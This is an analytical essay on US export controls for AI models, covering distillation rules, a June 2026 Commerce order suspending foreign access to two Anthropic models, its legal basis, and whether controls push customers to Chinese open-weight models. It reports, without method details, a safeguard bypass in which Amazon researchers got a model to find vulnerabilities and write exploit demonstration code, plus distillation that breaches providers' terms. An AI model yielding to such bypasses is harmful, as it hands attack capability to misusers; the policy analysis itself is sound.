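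Under the 2025 rule, whether a model counted as trained without US technology would have depended on how its chips were made, which the developer might not know. A chip from a Chinese or European brand would not have qualified if the factory that made it used American machines. The developer would have needed chips from a factory free of the specified US technology, or chips too slow to be on the control list. BIS thought the second option unrealistic because it believed nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips. Today, using chips made without that technology doesn't change the export-control status of a model's weights, but it gives the developer a supply of chips that Washington can't cut off.

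### Distillation

The Singapore case raises the hardest question because its developer uses an American model without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities with much less computing power than the stronger model's training took.

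A threshold based on computing power would miss such a model, so BIS added a counting rule to 4E091. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train it.

Suppose the Singapore company used 3 × 10^25 operations of its own, a fifth of them to train on answers from a closed American model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The American model's training operations would count toward the company's total, raising it to more than 2.3 × 10^26, well over the threshold. If the company had used those answers in only a twentieth of its training, its total would have stayed at 3 × 10^25 and its model would have been exempt.

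The counting rule had gaps. Outsiders don't know how many operations went into most closed models, so the Singapore company could only have estimated its total. Answers that someone had already posted publicly didn't count toward that total. Even in full force, the 2025 rule would not have covered a distilled model whose developer published the weights.

The remaining rules don't address distilled models. A distilled model contains none of the American model's weights or code, and its developer trained it abroad. There is a separate dispute over whether the questions sent to the American model and its answers were an export. The developer may still be breaking a contract, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models to build competing products.

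According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often complained that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities by systematically querying them. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its open models, so the 2025 rule would not have covered them in any case.

Developers everywhere use distillation, usually on their own models. The complaint is about developers who distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. It is hard to say how much distillation contributes to the progress of Chinese models.

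Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A hosted model supplies answers to learn from, but the developer still needs a capable model to train on them, and that takes chips, data and skilled engineers. However, good answers to difficult problems are expensive to produce any other way, so distillation could save the developer a lot of money.

How much Chinese open models depend on distillation matters for the argument that controls on closed models drive customers to open ones. If Chinese open models improve mainly through distillation, cutting off access to American closed models would also slow their improvement. If distillation is one factor among several, they would keep improving while American developers lost the customers.

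## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Both models were closed, with no weights released to customers, so the government was in effect treating the use of a model as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, improved a safeguard, and brought them back on 1 July.

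### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic had shared an earlier version of Mythos with a limited group in April, warning that its ability to find software vulnerabilities made it too risky to distribute widely. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that by early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme.

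On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners, for defending computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreign citizens on US work visas, including Anthropic's own employees, but not green-card holders.

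Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off all users, including Americans, from both models but kept its other models available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was evaluating them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for internal tools that might be calling the models automatically.

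Lutnick used what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It lets BIS tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, without publishing a rule or taking comments. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China as recently as 2025. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The government can therefore act within a day, but no other department has to review its reasons first.

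### Conflicting accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials, and two of them told Amodei that the National Security Agency had verified the finding, according to news reports collected in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*.

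Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but not that it was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order, argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

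If a Chinese model can do the same work, withholding Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker from doing it. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, using only the vulnerabilities from one report, and officials may have worried about what else the bypass could unlock. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, but Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos gave officials a reason to take any bypass seriously. The technical details of Amazon's claim were still unclear in late July, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

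The accounts also conflict on other points:

- **Whether the government had approved the release.** A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Both could be true if officials changed their minds after they heard from Amazon.
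- **Whether China was involved.** A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the order. Lutnick's letter did mention a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models.
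- **What would end the order.** The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. If that was the real condition, a better safeguard would not have been enough, yet the government lifted the order soon after Anthropic built one.
- **Who judged the risk.** Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments. He said that the assessing was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

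Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, but two facts suggest one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order. Neither fact helps much in judging whether the bypass was serious.

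### Is answering a prompt an export?

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce the power to issue the order.

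For ordinary customers, the order was lawful only if all of these premises hold:

1. The model is something that the EAR cover.
2. Letting a foreign person send prompts to the model and read its answers counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. The powers that Lutnick cited allow a licence requirement for the whole world.

#### Whether the EAR cover the model

Closed weights are the easiest case for Commerce, because the EAR cover almost everything in the United States that hasn't been published. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick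 didn't identify the item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996.

#### Whether access is a release

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the server sends back only the answer. The weights stay on the server, so it is hard to say that the model has left the United States.

The deemed export rule applies to a foreign customer inside the United States, so the question is whether using the model releases its technology. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology and that "potential access" is not enough. Even briefly seeing an item may not be enough. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the architecture. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which left cloud services outside the EAR, were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to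 Anthropic.

The rules for ordinary programs also count against Commerce. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable 5 user gets less than that, because the user never receives a copy of the software. This exclusion doesn't cover customers abroad, since sending object code out of the country is still an export, but they don't receive a copy either.

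Congress seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. A pending bill is only weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is stronger evidence, because it requires a licence for the chips and doesn't declare cloud computing an export.

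#### The best arguments for Commerce

Rozenshtein suggests avoiding the problem by treating the model's answer, rather than the model itself, as the export. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user something necessary for developing or using a controlled tool for cyberattacks, that information may itself be "technology" under the EAR, and the user has clearly received it. Commerce could add that nobody can predict which prompts will get past the filters, so the only safe course is to stop all foreign use until the filters work.

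This is probably the strongest argument for the order, but it covers only a small part of what the order did. A contract that Fable 5 drafts for a Canadian lawyer is not attack technology. The case for banning every foreign use therefore depends on Anthropic's filters having been inadequate, which the two sides dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter didn't mention individual outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. Answers the model has not yet written are also potential access at most.

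Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a release because competitors can use it for distillation, which gradually copies the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review argues that if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't turn object code into a release, the chance of distillation shouldn't turn access into one. Reverse engineering recovers the original program while distillation produces a different model, so distillation looks even less like a release in law, though the practical loss may be larger.

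The order had a much stronger legal basis for foreign employees who handle the weights. But Rozenshtein noted that it risked barring some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguard.

#### Whether the cited powers reach the whole world

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on is section 744.22 of the EAR (15 CFR 744.22), which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the section against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government's best reply is that Anthropic couldn't tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer, so a narrower order would have been easy to get around.

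The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House members from each party asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process of interagency review and public notice. Kessler's testimony that "is informed" letters need no interagency review answers part of their question, but doesn't settle whether Commerce can use such a letter to skip the steps for identifying an emerging technology.

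Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an executive power of great economic importance. Rasser says the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. Treasury has a statute that more plainly covers services, and its sanctions on Russia already include some cloud services. But Congress has barred controls on "informational materials" under that statute, and Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

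No court ruled on these questions. Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The order looks weak as applied to ordinary customers, though Forecast International warns that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. Commerce can still make the same claim against another developer.

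### The repair and the settlement

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5. So the government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if it was mainly worried about who could use the model, since Mythos 5 had a short list of vetted users while Fable 5 was open to anyone.

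Meanwhile Anthropic was training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often. As a safety margin, the company had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic says the Amazon technique only got past the blocks on requests in that margin and did not reach anything dangerous.

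According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, it is less clear why the government needed to order a worldwide shutdown. The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one somebody finds. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

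Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported. In its own post, Anthropic also promised:

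- early access for government testers to important new models and their safeguards;
- prompt notice to the government of significant jailbreaks;
- staff and computing power for joint security research.

The two sides had argued over how serious the bypass was without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. It might have narrowed the June dispute, because Anthropic mainly argued that the Amazon technique added nothing to what weaker models could do.

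Anthropic could make this repair because it hosted the model. It withdrew access within hours, and when it restored access, every request went through the new classifier. If the weights had been public, users could have kept running the old version on their own machines, and neither Anthropic nor Commerce could have made them install the classifier.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated that the company had shared the partners' names with the government, whereas Wingrove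 and Metz reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared a general release after further testing, and OpenAI set it for 9 July.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limit as voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic received. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models and expressly avoided a licensing system. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the executive order's path. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* calls the voluntary framework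 coercive in practice. No similar letter to another AI developer seems to have become public, but BIS sends these letters in confidence, so one could exist.

### What the shutdown can show about avoidance

Satellite builders could remove American parts, and chip companies could look for factories without American machines, but Anthropic had nothing comparable to remove. Publishing the weights might have ended the licence requirement, because section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR and published weights are not. But publishing them would also have given the model, without its classifiers, to the users Commerce was worried about. In practice, only customers could avoid the order, by switching to another model.

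The order made relying on American models look riskier. Customers learned that Washington could cut off a hosted model within hours and without a transition period, and that being an American company was no protection. European officials and other allies complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. Rasser argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes companies and governments towards rival technology, especially now that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as capable. The argument is plausible, but Rasser makes it to support a proposal for a new review agency and doesn't measure how many customers switched.

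The episode would be a poor test of that claim in any case. The models were gone for less than three weeks, which is little time for a business to choose a replacement, test it and check its contracts and data rules. Anthropic also cut off everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group of Fable 5 customers to compare with those who lost access. The study of Chinese companies on the Entity List had such a group. The nearest substitutes were other closed American models, such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so customers who switched to one of them were still just as exposed to a later order.

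Customers' response may also have depended on what they thought had caused the order. Those who blamed the feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon had a reason to leave Anthropic, but not to leave American models. OpenAI's delay two weeks later gave them a reason to worry about other American developers too.

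## Do controls move customers to open-weight and non-US models?

On 1 July 2026, as the June order on Anthropic's models came to an end, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argued that controls teach other countries not to depend on American AI and "push them to embrace Chinese open-source models". That is a claim about customers, and it holds only if all of these are true:

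1. Customers noticed that they could lose access to American models.
2. Open-weight or non-US models are good enough for their work.
3. Switching is cheap enough to be worth it.
4. They switched.
5. They would not have switched anyway.

Many customers have moved. Chinese models now handle about half of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. But most of the rise came before June, when the US government had not yet cut anyone off from a model, so the claim that controls move customers depends mainly on whether these customers would have moved anyway.

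### Who noticed the risk

The order did worry some customers. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, called the loss of the models "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative, according to *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said in the same report that a product that depends on one frontier model is much less reliable.

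Companies that sell alternatives drew attention to the order. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, posted that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Graylin and Rosenwasser call Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, within days of the order, the market's reply. But a company can't train a model of that size in a few days, so the order could have affected the post and perhaps the launch date, not the decision to build the model.

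Officials were less sure about the effect. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said it was "too early to tell". No published survey seems to have asked a representative group of customers whether the order changed their plans, so the evidence that customers noticed it is a few interviews, mostly with founders of small companies.

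### Good enough for which work?

DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Gordon. V4 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in February and March. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the gap for the top Chinese models at six to nine months, Xu reported in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It came third on a widely used index of AI ability, about level with Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank.

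The best Chinese models were therefore close to the models Anthropic kept online in June, but behind the ones it had to switch off. That is enough for many customers. Justin Summerville, who works on data at OpenRouter, told CNBC that the newest open models had proved useful for all but the most complex tasks (Xu). Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models come from* that the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had switched to Moonshot's Kimi.

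The order on Fable 5 is a difficult case for the claim that controls move customers to open-weight and non-US models. It hit hardest the customers who used Fable 5 because nothing else could do the work, and they had the worst substitutes. Customers whose work didn't need Fable 5 could already have been using something much cheaper. The order would therefore mostly have moved customers who feared that a later order might reach the ordinary models they relied on.

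### What it costs to leave

Changing models on OpenRouter takes little technical work. Elsewhere, Taboga points out, a customer may have to lose its conversation history, connect the new model to its other software, set up access permissions again, and rewrite prompts and tests written for the old model. Banks, hospitals and public agencies also need a supplier they can hold liable. A downloaded model doesn't come with one, and Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence make a Chinese supplier harder to accept.

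A hosting company can solve part of this problem. Many Americans use Chinese models through paid hosts that keep the data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). But the customer then has to choose a host as well as a model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models in late 2025, found that the same model varied between hosts in speed, how much text it could take in, compatibility with other software and error handling.

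The savings can also be smaller than the difference in token prices. Kimi K3's output tokens cost 70 percent less than Fable 5's, but K3 used far more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Running a full set of standard tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, a saving of 57 percent. K3 also produced its answers less than half as fast, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions temporarily because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one.

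These costs seemed to hold customers back for a while. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open models that performed nearly as well. Less than a year later, the closed models of the four leading American developers handled 23 percent. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but customers were clearly much less tied to closed models than they had seemed.

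### What the usage figures count

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage "among the top models" in 2026. The second figure leaves out smaller models. AIGazine, a minor news site, had published it by 16 April, so the June order can't have caused it. Other counts from OpenRouter's data use different groups of models or customers. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) covers the nine largest vendors, and Human Progress quotes CNBC's figures for American companies only.

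| What is counted | Earlier share of tokens | Later share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models, among the top models | Under 2% (late 2024) | About 61% (by April 2026) | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| Chinese models, among the nine largest vendors | 15% (April 2025) | 52% (April 2026) | CodeSOTA |
| Chinese models, used by US companies | 4.5% (first half of 2025) | 30 to 46% (February to early July 2026) | Human Progress |
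| Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | 62% (January 2026) | 23% (July 2026) | Taboga |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 55% (January 2026) | 33% (June 2026) | Asharq Al-Awsat |

The figures for American companies disagree most. CNBC reported on 7 July that the Chinese share had never gone above 46 percent in any week. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* puts the share at 63 percent for the first week of July. The share may have jumped in a few days, but more likely the two estimates measure different things.

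All these figures describe OpenRouter users, who are unusual. Developers who use a marketplace of models probably want to be able to switch. The data leave out people who pay for a ChatGPT subscription, banks that buy directly from Anthropic, and universities that run open models on their own machines. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) lists DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens among the companies trying Chinese models. But Airbnb told CNBC that its AI "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*), so a company can be on such a list while doing most of its work on American models.

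Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. CodeSOTA warns that premium vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token as others. If Chinese models handled 61 percent of tokens and every other token cost ten times as much, they would receive only about 14 percent of the spending. Not every American model is that expensive, so the true share is probably higher, but it would still be far below 61 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) found that spending rose only 7.6-fold between January and November while paid tokens rose 44-fold.

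American developers lost share in a market that was growing very fast. Taboga estimates that weekly use of the four leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew almost 40-fold from January 2025 to July 2026. Much of the growth in the use of cheap models may therefore come from work that nobody would have paid for an expensive model to do, rather than work that customers moved from an American company.

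#### Downloads, derivatives and research papers

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models on the site were based on Chinese models.

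A download counts the same whether it runs a service for a million people or is never used. Counts of derivatives include compressed copies and merged models as well as useful adaptations. Most importantly, these figures compare open models only with each other. A developer who replaces Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen has switched from one open-weight model to another, so US controls on closed models do not explain the switch.

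Researchers have also moved toward open-weight and non-US models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that open-weight models made up 59.3 percent of model uses in scientific papers that used several model families. Those papers often compare models, so including one doesn't mean the researchers preferred it. In papers that used a single family, Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of open-weight use, while Google's open model Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent of papers and OpenAI's in 0.7 percent.

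#### "80 percent of US start-ups"

People often repeat that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese AI models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes the number to one partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who called it "a rough estimate". The number is one investor's impression, probably based on the start-ups the firm meets, and not a survey result.

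The popular version also leaves out a condition. In Luong's wording, the start-ups use Chinese base models to develop derivatives, meaning that they adapt a model for their own business. A start-up that just pays for Claude or ChatGPT doesn't do that. If a quarter of start-ups adapt open models and 80 percent of those choose a Chinese one, 20 percent of all start-ups would be adapting Chinese models. The estimate also predates the June order by at least three months.

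### The weeks around 12 June

Only one published comparison seems to cover the weeks before and after the order. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned article, used OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each developer's weekly share of prompt tokens, the text that customers send to a model. The last row of this table adds up the article's figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

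| Developer | Week before the launch (2–8 June) | Week of the order (9–15 June) | Two weeks later (23–29 June) | Change since the week of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 points |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 points |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 points |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 points |
| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 65.8% | −1.8 points |

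The article's numbers only weakly support its conclusion that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The combined Chinese share was slightly lower at the end of June than before the order, because DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost share while Z.ai gained it. Market shares don't show which customers moved where. Customers of other Chinese models may have moved to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and some of Anthropic's may have gone to OpenAI, whose share rose by 1.6 points after the week of the order.

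Anthropic's loss is also small. Its share peaked at 20.7 percent in the week the company launched Fable 5, and by the end of June it was only 1.5 points below its level in the week before the launch. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 percent in two weeks.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Z.ai's share was not zero in early June, since the article's daily figures give its older model nearly 2 percent of traffic. GLM-5.2 also came out the same week the order took effect, and new models usually attract a surge of users. The venture capitalist Tunguz observes that demand for open models on OpenRouter jumps with each launch. Vercel, which runs a similar service, told CNBC that no model in 2026 had gained users as fast as GLM-5.2, but this growth could have happened without the order.

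The article stops on 29 June, so it can't show whether customers returned when Fable 5 did. It is hard to tell from later figures, because OpenAI planned a general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July and Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week after that. Cheng wrote on 23 July that Chinese models had more than four times the traffic of American ones. By September the ratio was under three to one, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The two sources may count traffic differently, but these figures don't suggest that the Chinese lead kept widening after the order.

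Investors seem to have expected Chinese developers to compete mostly with each other. Around the release of Kimi K3, Z.ai's shares fell 35 percent and MiniMax's fell 17 percent, while contracts tracking the value of Anthropic fell 2 percent and those tracking OpenAI fell 5 percent. Taboga cautions that other news moved markets on the same days and that these contracts trade in low volumes on cryptocurrency exchanges.

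### Reasons to switch without any control

The timing is the strongest evidence against the claim that controls move customers to open-weight and non-US models. Chinese models first overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February 2026, according to Cheng. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that by 22 November they had led for 30 weeks in a row, so that run began around the start of May. By 2 June, open-weight models from all countries already had 69 percent of the tokens that Tunguz could classify.

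American companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than 30 percent in February 2026. Export controls did not cause this rise, because before June these companies had no reason to fear that a control would cut them off from an American model. Most of them say the reason was price.

In June, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, according to Gordon. A commentary in Fortune (2026) put the price of a million tokens of input at $0.14 for DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash and $5 for GPT-5.5. Lindy, a start-up that makes an AI assistant, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in the same month as the order. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, cited cost rather than US policy. Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, ahead of payroll, and DeepSeek "was just 10x cheaper", according to WNYC's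 *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

There is some evidence that price matters less than this suggests. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But the study compares different models at one time, and the expensive ones are usually better, which hides the effect of price. EconoTimes followed prices and use over time and found a much stronger response. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew by more than 5 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. This probably overstates the effect, since the cheaper models were also improving.

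Customers also had reasons unrelated to cost. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its own documents or products, which developers of closed models allow only in limited ways. Meinhardt and colleagues think people adopted DeepSeek's early models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many uses, rather than because they were the best.

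Customers can download and run Chinese models only because the developers publish the weights, which they do mostly for reasons unrelated to US export controls. Publishing earns researchers a reputation abroad, and competition pushed even Baidu, whose chief executive had defended closed models, to release weights in June 2025. Beijing has promoted open platforms since its 2017 AI plan. According to Luong, the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

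Critics of export controls have a better argument here about chips than about models. Chinese developers had too few advanced chips, so they designed models that need less computing power, which helped make them cheap to run. Luong calls it an open question whether China chose openness or adapted to necessity. If chip controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficient open models, the controls helped create the substitutes that American customers now buy. But that would be different from customers leaving because they fear losing access, and it would not show that controls on closed models have the same effect.

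Price would usually matter more than the fear of losing access to a model. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on an American model and could do the same work with an open one for $400,000. Switching would save it $600,000 a year. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year of an order that would cost it $500,000 in lost work, its expected loss is $25,000 a year. The risk could decide the choice only if the prices were close or an interruption would do enormous damage, as it might to a hospital or a government.

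### Hedging, and moving to another American company

A customer who fears an interruption can keep its American supplier and add another. Michels told AFP that large companies used to choose either Anthropic or OpenAI, but now "no one buys only one". Poe Zhao, an analyst whom *Quantitative Analysis* quotes from a Reuters report, expected developers to send some requests to GLM-5.2 rather than replace everything overnight. Such a hedge would barely show up in usage figures, because the customer would keep the second model ready without using it much. The June order may therefore have changed contracts and software more than traffic.

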